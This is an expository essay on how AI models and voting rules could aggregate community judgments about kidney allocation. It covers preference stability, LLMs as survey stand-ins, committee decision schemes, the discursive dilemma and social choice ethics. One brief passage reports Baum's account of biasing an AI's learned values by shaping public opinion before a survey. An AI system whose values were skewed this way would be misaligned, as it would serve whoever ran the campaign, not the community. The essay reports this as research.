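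How far apart two patients must be in the ranking depends on how the measured accuracy is interpreted. If models get 90% of pairs right when the patients are nine places apart, they do worse on closer pairs. With that accuracy and 100 people, the inequality behind the proof requires a gap of about 35 places, so it can't be met on a list of ten patients, where the largest possible gap is nine.

Simulations gave better results than the theorem guarantees. Kahng and colleagues generated rankings of 40 options by 100 people, added errors, and checked how often the Borda count reversed a pair. It never reversed one when the simulated people's rankings clustered around a single order and the predictions put neighbors in the right order at least 77% of the time. When predictions about neighbors were barely better than chance, it reversed pairs with nearly equal scores up to about 40% of the time,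 but the rate fell quickly as the gap in scores widened. The low-noise runs were easier partly because the simulated people in them largely agreed with one another. The simulations covered only the Borda count, so they don't show how often Copeland or Kemeny would fail in practice.

The theorem assumes that errors are independent from person to person, equally common for everyone, and scattered around the true ranking. If every model underrates older patients, the Borda count will too. With only two patients, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so it gives no extra protection against errors. The stability of a result also doesn't make it right. In the example, Borda puts B first with or without errors, but someone could still think A should win because 55 people rank A first.

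*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the error in an estimated Borda score shrinks as more people answer, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. Asking more people therefore reduces the error that comes from who happened to be in the sample, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the models make about everyone.

### How often people change their answers

A prediction can also be wrong because the person gives a different answer on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this by repeatedly asking people to choose between the same kidney patients. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled so that people would not recognize the repeated pairs. The results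 cover 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

When one patient had a much stronger case, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, they did so only 86–88% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers on controversial pairs around 10–18% of the time across the two studies. In the larger study, 47 of the 52 people changed at least one answer.

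On one controversial pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they changed their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept it, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. People changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This makes individual models harder to build, because answers to close pairs reveal the most about a person's weights.

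Day-to-day changes in a person's answers also limit how accurate any model can be. If someone chooses Patient A 86% of the time and there is no way to tell on which days they will choose differently, no model can predict more than 86% of their answers.

When people's answers vary, the group ranking can depend on whether the system predicts their usual answers or their answers on a given day. Suppose 55 people choose A over B on 60% of occasions, and 45 people choose A on 10% of occasions. If everyone's usual answer counts as a vote, A wins 55–45. But on an average day only 33 + 4.5 = 37.5 people would vote for A, and B would win easily. A system that turns each prediction into a full vote therefore picks A, while one that adds up the predicted probabilities picks B. Usual answers are the better choice if people's answers change because of lapses of attention, but the probabilities represent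 people better if they are torn between the options.

Boerstler and colleagues found a near-tie of this kind in their data. Patient A received 52.9% of all answers on one pair, but the researchers doubted that A was the group's choice because people changed their answers so often. The small sample is at least as good a reason for doubt, since with 52 people the figure could easily be off by seven percentage points even if no one had changed their answers.

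They also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Models fitted to a simulated person who always answered consistently agreed on 88.6%, so part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. The six-point gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with each other, since the comparison between people used models trained on all of each person's sessions.

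A larger survey by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that 6–20% of answers changed, depending on the pair. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models both shifted than for people who were steady in both respects. The people who shifted tended to weigh more features, and their models usually became less accurate over time.

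A virtual democracy would therefore represent some people much better than others. If the people who are hard to predict mostly favor one group of patients, such as those who have waited longest, those patients could lose a vote they would have won if it had used people's true judgments.

The form of the question can also cause prediction errors. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that the same people's moral judgments can fully reverse from one task to another. A model trained on a person's choices between two patients may therefore fail to predict how that person would rate the same patients one at a time.

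### What a weighted sum misses

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about their reasons for choosing one patient over another. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and chose between patients in three pairs, two of which came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. Four people changed an opinion during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

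Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached around five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Several ignored small differences in features they considered important, and some used a feature only to break ties.

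People could also give the same answer for different reasons. Some participants counted past drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the disease. Two such people might have identical weights but disagree about a patient who had stopped drinking years ago.

Suppose 60 of 100 people give priority to patients with children, regardless of how many, and the other 40 give extra priority for each child. Patient A has four children, and Patient B has one child and has waited longer. The 60 choose B because of the longer wait, while the 40 choose A. A weighted sum must give each additional child the same number of points, so it overrates A for all 60. If this changes the prediction for 15 of them, A wins 55–45. These errors don't cancel out, because they all favor the patient with more children.

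A more flexible model, such as a decision tree, can learn thresholds, but only with enough answers on both sides of each one. Asking people directly whether a fourth child matters as much as the first would take less time.

### Language models as stand-ins for a community

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), which have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, could replace surveys, using questions about kidney allocation that people had already answered in earlier studies. The LLMs dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Their developers have since released newer models, whose specific preferences may differ.

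The LLMs usually chose the same patient as most people when nearly everyone agreed. On controversial pairs, most LLMs often chose the patient that the majority of people rejected. The LLMs also weighed features differently from people. On the eight patient profiles from the kidney exchange survey, many LLMs put drinking habits before age, while people put age first. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. When patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer.

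The LLMs' answers were also much more uniform. Dickerson and colleagues showed each LLM 14 pairs of patients 60 times. People had chosen the less popular patient in 17.3% of their responses, but the LLMs did so in 0.2–6.2%.

When people could choose a coin flip, they did so fairly evenly across the questions, while the LLMs rarely chose it. Replacing the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of the LLMs.

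Dickerson and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) four smaller LLMs on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 54–58% to 69–77% when participants had to choose a patient, but a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%. The fine-tuned LLMs also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

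A hospital can't replace a survey by asking one LLM the same question 1,000 times. Suppose the community would split 55–45 for Patient A, but the LLM chooses B 97% of the time. The simulated vote would be about 970–30 for B, which gives the wrong winner and hides how divided the community is. No aggregation rule can fix this, because all 1,000 votes come from the same source. Asking the LLM to imitate individual people doesn't easily solve the problem either, since Dickerson and colleagues found that showing it a few of someone's earlier answers did not recover that person's preferences.

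Anyone who wants to use an LLM as a stand-in for community members would have to check it against their real answers, including how often they disagree or decline to choose. Collecting those answers would give the hospital the data to fit ordinary individual models.

### Coin flips, ties and abstentions

People who decline to choose may think the patients are equally deserving, want more information, or object to the question. Unlike someone who wants more information, someone who finds the patients equal has given an opinion about them. Offering these as separate answers helps because a rule may need to treat them differently.

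Suppose 40 of 100 people choose Patient A, 35 choose B and 25 choose a coin flip.

| Treatment of the 25 coin flips | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | A wins 40–35 |
| Give each patient half a vote | A wins 52.5–47.5 |
| Flip a coin for each person | A wins 79% of the time, B wins 11%, and 10% are ties |
| Require more than half of all 100 people | Neither patient wins |

Giving each patient half of an undecided person's vote is better than flipping a coin, which adds randomness for no benefit. With two patients and equal weights, half votes always give the same winner as leaving the undecided people out. The last option is to send the case to a fallback, such as the ethics committee, which makes sense if many people say they need more information.

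When stakeholder groups are weighted, counting each undecided person as half a vote for each option can produce a different winner from leaving them out. In a hypothetical case, clinicians and patients each have half the total weight. Patients favor B by 60% to 40%, while 20% of clinicians choose A, 10% choose B and 70% are undecided. With half votes, A gets 20% + 35% = 55% of the clinicians' votes and 47.5% of the total, so B wins. If the hospital leaves out the undecided clinicians but keeps the group's full weight, the 30% who chose carry all of that weight. A then gets two-thirds of the clinicians' votes and 53% of the total, so A wins.

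Longer lists need a rule for ties within one person's ranking. Someone might rank A and B equally, with C below them. If the Borda count gives a patient one point only for each patient ranked lower, A and B get one point each, so this person gives two points in total instead of the usual three. Adding half a point for each tie gives A and B 1.5 points each and restores the person's full influence. Pairwise majority needs no adjustment because it only compares how many people prefer each patient in a pair.

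The group vote can also end in a tie. Kahng and colleagues break ties arbitrarily, which is fine in a proof, but a hospital should specify its tie-breaking method in advance, such as a lottery or priority for the patient who has waited longer. It could also treat a predicted near-tie as a tie. With 100 people and 80% accuracy, random errors typically shift a patient's total by about four votes, so a predicted 53–47 result is too close to show who would win a real vote.

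### Correcting people or correcting the result

The proposal is to correct each person's modeled judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias. A hospital could instead combine the uncorrected judgments and then adjust the group result. The two procedures can give different winners, as an invented example with five people shows. In the example, positive numbers favor Patient A, and two of A's supporters are influenced by a bias they would reject if they noticed it.

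| Person | Lead for A | Part due to bias | After removing each person's own bias | After removing the average bias from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.4 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2.6 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2.6 |
| Vote | A, 3–2 | | B, 4–1 | A, 3–2 |
| Average lead | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Correcting each person's scores before the vote changes two votes, and B wins. Subtracting the average bias from everyone's scores changes no votes, because it takes too little from the two biased people and something from everyone else. If the hospital averages scores instead of counting votes, the two methods give the same result, because the average of the corrected scores equals the average score minus the average bias. The order of correcting and voting also matters when people's answers are unstable. In the earlier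 example with 55 and 45 people, correcting for this by working out each person's usual answer before the vote changed the winner from B to A.

Correcting bias person by person is fairer to people who don't share it, but it requires estimating each person's bias from perhaps a few dozen answers, some of which would change if the person were asked again a week later. The average bias in a large group is much easier to estimate. Checking the final ranking can also catch errors that are too small to detect in any one model. For example, if postal codes slightly lower Black patients' scores in every model, the racial comparison described earlier could reveal the combined effect. But adjusting the ranking also overrides the judgments of people who weren't biased.

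Both procedures depend on recognizing an error. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case their early answers represent them better, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers do. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

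## Predicting what a committee would decide after discussion

The methods described so far combine views that people form on their own. Members of a hospital ethics committee talk before they decide, so even a perfect tally of their prior views may not match what they decide.

A new fact or argument may change a member's mind in the meeting, or she may give way to a confident colleague without agreeing with him. The decision also depends on whether the chair takes a vote, insists on unanimity, or has the committee settle each criterion before it decides about the patient.

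### Social decision schemes

The psychologist James Davis published a way to describe this process in 1973. His paper, *Group decision and social interaction*, starts from the members' individual preferences and uses explicit hypotheses about the effects of discussion to predict the group's decision. The calculation has two parts. The distribution of prior views gives the probability of each possible split among the members. A social decision scheme is a table that gives the chance of each verdict for each split. For a committee of five, the chance of choosing Patient A over Patient B is

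π₀d₀ + π₁d₁ + … + π₅d₅

where πₖ is the probability that k members favor A before the meeting, and dₖ is the chance that the committee then chooses A.

Suppose each member independently favors A with probability 0.6. The last three columns show dₖ under three different schemes.

| Members who favor A | Probability of this split | Majority decides | Chance equals A's share of members | A needs unanimity |
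|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall chance of choosing A | | 0.683 | 0.600 | 0.078 |

The same prior views can give A a chance of between 8% and 68%, depending on the decision scheme. A committee that simply votes follows the majority scheme. If one member, equally likely to be any of the five, persuades the rest, A's chance equals A's share. The unanimity scheme might apply if B has waited longer and the committee will pass over B only when everyone agrees.

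Many committees probably fall in between. If majorities of four or five always prevail but three-to-two majorities prevail only 75% of the time, A's chance is 0.654. If the chair's view settles every three-to-two split, A's chance is 0.636, and a forecaster needs to know the chair's view as well as how many members are on each side.

These figures also depend on the members forming their views independently. If they all read the same case summary and always agree, every split is five to nothing, and A's chance is 0.6 under all of these schemes.

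Models of each member could predict how the committee would split on each case. If three members favor A and two favor B, the schemes in the table give A a chance of 1, 0.6 and 0. But prediction errors matter a great deal in such a small group. When the true split is three to two for A and each model is right 80% of the time, independently, the models predict a majority for A only 65% of the time.

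A hospital could estimate the rule its committee follows by recording members' private votes before each meeting and the committee's verdict afterward. Past verdicts alone are not enough, because several rules can fit them. Close cases are the most informative, but the hospital would need about 80 three-to-two splits to have a good chance of distinguishing a committee that follows such majorities 75% of the time from one that follows them 60% of the time. While the hospital collects those cases, the committee might get a new chair, which could change how it decides.

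### The discursive dilemma

Counting members for and against giving a patient priority also leaves out their reasons. Suppose a three-member committee agrees that a patient should get priority if and only if she is both in urgent need and likely to benefit.

| | Urgent need? | Likely to benefit? | Priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
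| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem called the discursive dilemma. The patient gets priority if the chair asks for votes on the two criteria, but not if the chair asks for a vote on priority itself.

List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers groups that judge at least two premises and the statement that both are true. It shows that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

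- Universal domain: the procedure accepts any combination of judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a statement depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every statement.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts either each statement or its negation, and its judgments never contradict one another.

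The table contains the main idea of a proof. The statements "she is in urgent need", "she is likely to benefit" and "she should not get priority" each have two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity require the committee to accept all of them or reject all of them. Both options are contradictory, because accepting them all denies priority to a patient who meets both criteria, and rejecting them all gives priority to a patient who meets neither.

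We can enlarge the committee by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each statement, so the argument works for any odd number of members from three upward. In a committee with an even number of members, half might say that the need is urgent and half that it is not. The procedure would then have to accept both claims or reject both.

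The result resembles Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings rather than judgments about connected statements. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares the two. In both cases, restricting the range of disagreement can remove the problem. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the problem disappears if the members can be lined up so that, on every statement, all those who accept it stand to one side of all those who reject it.

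No such line exists for the committee in the table. But if Member 3 had rejected both criteria, the order 1, 2, 3 would work, and the majority would agree with Member 2 on everything. This condition resembles the single-peaked preferences described earlier, except that the line orders the people instead of the options. A committee might satisfy it if its members differed only in how strict they were, but not if one member was strict about urgency and another about benefit.

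### Voting on premises or conclusions

Voting on premises gives the committee reasons for its decision, so a doctor can tell patients which criteria decided the case. It violates systematicity, because the conclusion no longer depends on how many members accept it. Voting on conclusions follows what most members want to do, but leaves the committee without an agreed reason. In the example, the doctor could not tell the patient which criterion she failed, because a majority thinks she meets both.

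Premise voting can even overrule a unanimous committee. Suppose there is a third criterion, that the patient can keep up with follow-up care, and each of the three members thinks the patient fails a different criterion. Each criterion still passes by two votes to one, so the patient gets priority although all three members oppose it.

It also gives members a reason to misreport their views. Member 2 thinks the need is urgent but does not want the patient to get priority. She can get the result she prefers by also voting "no" on urgency. When the committee votes on the conclusion, she has nothing to gain from misreporting her view.

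When the criteria have correct answers, the two methods make different kinds of mistakes. The table shows how often the committee reaches the correct decision if each of its three members is independently right about each criterion 80% of the time.

| The patient meets | Voting on premises | Voting on conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 80% | 70% |
| One criterion | 91% | 93% |
| Neither criterion | 98.9% | 99.5% |

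Premise voting is better at recognizing patients who deserve priority, and conclusion voting is slightly better at turning down those who don't. A hospital that considers missing an urgent patient worse than moving someone up by mistake therefore has a reason to vote on premises.

The dilemma also makes a committee's decision harder to predict. With the judgments in the first table, a committee that votes on premises gives the patient priority despite a two-to-one majority against it. If Members 2 and 3 had both doubted the benefit, the split on priority would have been the same, but the committee would have denied priority. A social decision scheme based only on that split can only average over such cases. The usual pairwise comparisons have the same limitation because they record which patient members think should come first, not whether each patient meets each criterion. A forecaster would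 have to model members' views on each criterion separately.

### How discussion changes views on health priorities

In *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999) tested whether discussion changes people's views about who should get care. They wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen patients at two general practices in York, England. Of the 207 who agreed to take part, the researchers invited 72, balanced by age and sex, and 60 came. The participants met in ten groups of five to seven for two meetings of about two hours, two weeks apart. Moderators made sure that everyone could speak but did not aim to provide new information. Participants filled in one questionnaire at the first meeting, before discussing the questions, and another at the end of the second.

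At first, about half the participants wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs, but many no longer did after the discussions. The questionnaire listed 21 characteristics that might raise or lower a patient's priority. Participants changed 105 answers from higher or lower priority to equal priority, and only 17 in the other direction. The number who chose equal priority for every characteristic rose from six to 11.

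This matters for kidney allocation because drinking often decides close cases. In the earlier five-person example, Patient B wins three to two because three people penalize Patient A's drinking. If discussion persuaded one of those three to drop the penalty, Patient A would win.

On a more general question, the number of participants who wanted lower priority for people largely responsible for their own illness rose only from 17 to 21 after discussion. But 18 of the 60 changed their answers, including nine who moved from equal to lower priority and six who moved from lower to equal. The general answers shifted slightly toward penalizing patients, while the answers about smoking, drinking and drugs shifted away from it. A forecaster who asked only one of these questions could easily have misjudged the effect of discussion on the other.

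Dolan and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion. People often change their answers anyway, as Boerstler and Keswani found with kidney patients. Random changes alone would be unlikely to produce a ratio of 105 to 17, but two weeks of private reflection might have contributed. *Does deliberation make a difference?*, a later study of a citizens' panel on health goals, noted that nobody had rigorously evaluated such methods in controlled studies with measurements before and after.

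The York study is closer to hospital decisions than most experiments because its questions were about real grounds for priority. However, the reported changes are in participants' private answers, not group verdicts. An experienced ethics committee might also change its views less, because its members have probably heard the arguments about smokers and drinkers many times.

### What groups agree to and what members believe

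A committee's verdict can differ from its members' private views even after the meeting. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, studied this with dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral norm to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist saves a trade deal that creates 10,000 jobs by hiding evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder. An author's manuscript of the study is a chapter of Keshmirian's dissertation, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021).

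In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups of four or five privately rated 16 such actions from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Each group then had three minutes to discuss each of eight cases and agree on a rating. Afterward, everyone privately rated all 16 cases again. The groups rated the actions as more acceptable than their members did in either private round, and ratings did not differ significantly between the two private rounds.

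The second experiment, with 70 people in 15 groups, took place by video call. The average rating was 3.87 before the discussion, 4.11 for the groups and 4.01 in private afterward. Only the difference between the ratings before discussion and the group ratings was statistically significant, so this experiment gives weaker evidence that the members returned to their earlier views. The shift during discussion was also small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

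Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that being in a group reduces the stress of approving of a norm violation. Participants reported less anxiety after the group stage than after the first private round. But when they judged the cases alone again, their anxiety fell further and their ratings dropped slightly. The researchers attribute the further fall in anxiety to a carry-over effect, but this pattern makes stress a less convincing explanation.

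If a committee's judgments differ from its members' own, the reason would matter to a hospital. A committee that cares more about outcomes than its members do might put more weight on survival, while one that cares less about norms might be more willing to break a promise to someone who has waited for years. A later preprint, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, uses a computational model to separate explanations like these.

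Groups whose members had privately found an action more acceptable before the discussion still tended to rate it higher together, which supports starting a forecast from members' prior views. However, the dilemmas were fictional, the participants had no responsibility for the outcome, and ranking patients rarely involves breaking a norm as serious as the one against killing. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a group's verdict can differ from its members' private views than of how a hospital committee's verdict would differ.

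Committee members may accept a verdict that differs from their own judgments. *Solidarity and cost management*, a Swiss study of priorities for health insurance, cites American research in which deliberation made participants more willing to abide by group decisions that differed from their own choices.

### Who moves the group

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied which group members have the most influence. They analyzed data from 3,288 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a TED conference in Vancouver. Participants rated the acceptability of controversial actions, such as abortion after 20 weeks, from 0 to 10 and said how confident they were. Groups of three then had up to two minutes per case to agree on a rating or report that they could not. In Buenos Aires, participants also gave new private ratings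 afterward.

Groups were less likely to agree when their members' ratings were further apart. They were more likely to agree when the member with the middle rating was confident and the member who found the action least acceptable was not. The middle member also had the most influence on the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues call people with firm but moderate views "confident grays", and think they mediate between the two extremes.

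Neither the simple average of the three ratings nor an average weighted by confidence accounted for the middle member's influence. If three members rate an action 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3 but the middle rating is 9. So a forecaster who averages the members' scores could be far off, and the median may be a better starting point.

Discussion did not consistently push groups in one direction. The average private rating became more extreme in 41.1% of the debates, became less extreme in 42.5%, and did not change in the rest. The average shift was 1.49 points when views became less extreme and 1.11 points when they became more extreme. A programmer therefore could not apply the same fixed correction to every tally.

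Members of groups that reached agreement also changed their minds in private. In these groups, the later rating of a member at one extreme was related to the initial rating of the member at the other. Navajas and colleagues found no such relationship in groups that failed to agree, or among 98 students who rated the cases twice without discussing them. Keshmirian and colleagues found that average private ratings barely changed, which is compatible with these results because an average can stay the same while people at opposite extremes move closer together.

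The researchers did not assign confidence at random, so confident moderates may have been influential because of some other trait. The discussions also lasted only two minutes, whereas a Dutch forum on which treatments the health system should pay for gave 24 citizens three weekends (Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues, 2020, *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*). In a hospital, a senior surgeon's rank may affect the committee's decision more than how moderate her views are.

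Still, two features of the experiment would be useful in a hospital forecast. Researchers could ask committee members how confident they are, which most pairwise surveys don't do. They could also predict how often a committee will fail to agree by adding a "no decision" column to the social decision scheme.

### AI simulations of committees

Developers have begun to simulate discussion by having several copies of an LLM exchange arguments. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) introduces ADEPT, a proof-of-concept system for medical dilemmas, in which each copy argues from a different ethical perspective. It points out that a real ethics committee usually considers each case with only one mix of perspectives. A simulation can rerun the case with a different panel, which could help a hospital find arguments its committee has missed or see whether a recommendation depends on who is on the panel. But each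 copy represents an ethical theory rather than a particular nurse or surgeon, so the panel's verdict does not predict what the committee would decide.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether groups of LLMs show the same shift as groups of people. Six LLMs, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, answered moral dilemmas alone or after discussion in pairs or groups of three. The study's poster reports that in "personal" dilemmas, where the harm is direct, discussion made the LLMs more accepting of harm that benefits more people, but that it had no clear effect in "impersonal" ones. GPT-4.1 showed the shift only in groups of three.

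The similarity to people does not show that LLMs can predict a committee's decisions. A simulation could get the average direction right and still be wrong about most individual verdicts. Priority decisions may also be more like the impersonal dilemmas, since a committee that ranks patients does not directly harm anyone. LLMs released since then may behave differently.

A simulated meeting can follow rules quite unlike those of a real one. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes agents that act as stakeholders in healthcare operations and score waiting, idle time and overtime. When they argue, each agent must give a reason of at most 30 words, pick another stakeholder and object to that stakeholder's position in one sentence. If an agent gives no valid response after two retries, the program reuses its scores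 from the previous round. In the results, a technical failure could look like a stakeholder refusing to change position. The system records every attempt, so an auditor could tell the two apart.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of LLMs' moral reasoning about healthcare, also cites research finding that small changes in a prompt can substantially alter LLMs' answers. The agents may also agree too much, given how uniform LLMs' answers were in Dickerson and colleagues' kidney tests. Suppose each real member of the five-person committee independently favors Patient A with probability 0.6, but each simulated member does so with probability 0.95. If A needs unanimity, A's chance before any discussion is 8% with the real committee and 77% with the simulated one.

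An AI could instead join a real meeting as a mediator, for example by drafting a compromise. Confident moderates had a lot of influence in Navajas and colleagues' groups, so the AI might change the verdict as well as help members reach one. Records of earlier meetings would then be less useful for predicting later verdicts.

A hospital could test a simulation by estimating its committee's social decision scheme from the private votes and verdicts it had collected. The simulation would need to predict new verdicts better than a simple majority of the private votes does. The test should focus on close cases, because the majority will usually match the verdict when nearly everyone agrees before the meeting.

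## Choosing the rule and limiting what it may decide

Accurate models of a hospital's patients, staff and ethics committee would not show which aggregation rule to use or which questions no vote should settle. Someone has to make these choices and defend them.

### Three choices before any vote

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of any AI meant to follow society's values into three choices: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). All three choices arise in hospitals.

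Standing is hardest to settle for people who can't answer a survey. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and children need transplants too. Parents can speak for them, but nobody has a similar relationship with people who will develop kidney failure in 20 years. Baum suggests proxies, who try to say what an absent group would want, but the hospital would have to choose them.

On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future benefits against present ones. Their estimates of the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a benefit loses value, ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a year of life ten years from now is worth about 1.9 times as much as a year now. At 5% it is worth about 0.6 times as much, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Some of this variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money or health,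 but Baum attributes much of it to their methods. A hospital deciding how much long-term survival should count could therefore get very different answers from the same community, depending on the method it used.

Designers can also try to measure what people would think after careful reflection. Baum doubts that this always gives better results. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose reasoning led him to conclude that people should not have children. This objection applies less to the kidney proposal because it corrects only ignorance, confusion and bias.

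Some views cannot be aggregated. One person may believe that a hospital must never consider past drinking, and another that a heavy drinker must never go ahead of someone who doesn't drink. Neither would accept any amount of waiting time in exchange, so both weights are in effect infinite and have no average. A modeler can cap the weights, but the model would then allow trade-offs that both people reject.

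Designers can't leave these choices to the process itself, because the process can't start without them. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which countries such as the United States introduced through votes cast only by men. He concludes that developers who hope to avoid ethical decisions by following society's views will fail. He accepts that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, but thinks this principle gives designers little guidance on how to arrange it.

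A survey can also be biased before it begins. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how someone could bias an AI system by changing the values it will learn. For example, an organization might run an advertising campaign about one group of patients just before a hospital surveys the public. Respondents would still answer honestly, so rules that discourage false answers would not help.

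### What social choice theory can settle

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should use social choice theory when people's feedback conflicts. They expect this to produce a fairer system, more accurate answers to factual questions and wider public support. They also want developers to avoid mistakes that voting theorists already understand.

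One such mistake involves clones, options that voters rank next to each other. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant gets the most first places, with 48%. A hospital could make the same mistake by listing two nearly identical waiting-list policies on one ballot. Some rules are independent of clones, meaning that adding a duplicate can't help or hurt the other options, but the Borda count badly fails this test.

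Conitzer and colleagues also give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, relabeled here as patients A, B, and C. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A.

| Rule | How it reaches a result | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination with a runoff | C has the fewest first places (6, against 8 for A and 9 for B), and A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A, B, C |
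| Ranked pairs | A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the rule breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest win | B, C, A |
| Borda count | C has 25 points, B has 24 and A has 20 | C, B, A |

Each rule gives the kidney to a different patient, and the theory explains why. Ranked pairs and the runoff are independent of clones, while small prediction errors are less likely to change the result under Borda than under ranked pairs. But no theorem determines which of these properties a hospital should care about more.

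In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue, partly in reply to Conitzer and colleagues, that combining people's views "merely relocates" moral decisions. Someone must still decide who takes part, how to represent their views and which rule to use. If developers hide those decisions inside a trained model, nobody can challenge them.

They disagree less than it first appears. Conitzer and colleagues list the same decisions among the questions developers must answer, and they don't claim that aggregation is morally neutral. Baum and Slavkovik also object to requiring anonymity, arguing that a voter's identity or experience can matter morally, but Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether more experienced evaluators should have more weight.

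The two sides do differ over how much social choice theory can contribute. Conitzer and colleagues think the field is well placed to guide developers, whereas Seth Baum thinks the focus should be on the moral choices, "not on social choice". Halpern and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, describe the task as establishing fair principles for including the values people actually hold, which seems to require both the theory and moral judgment. A committee needs to know how clones affect the Borda count to make an informed moral choice about using it. Even if it knew every theorem, it would still need a moral argument for giving the kidney to A, B or C.

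### Authority and fair procedure

A hospital could instead justify its rule by pointing to who chose it. A hospital board or national transplant network may have the legal power to choose it. In *The ethical canary*, a paper on how health institutions can justify their priorities, Charlton and DiStefano (2024) accept that legal and political authority gives decisions some legitimacy. But they point out that people may resist decisions they consider unjust, even in countries with trusted governments. Legal power also doesn't help a board or network decide which rule to choose.

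Another approach is to choose the rule by a fair procedure. The best-known framework for this in healthcare is "accountability for reasonableness", by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a protocol for a study of health commissioners in England, its premise is that people can agree on fair processes more easily than on principles. The framework has four conditions, which would apply to an aggregation rule roughly as follows:

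- Publicity: the hospital publishes the rule, the stakeholder weights and its reasons for choosing them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Resistance to prediction errors would qualify, but a benefit to one surgeon's patients would not.
- Appeals: patients and staff can challenge the rule, and the hospital can revise it.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the hospital meets the other three conditions.

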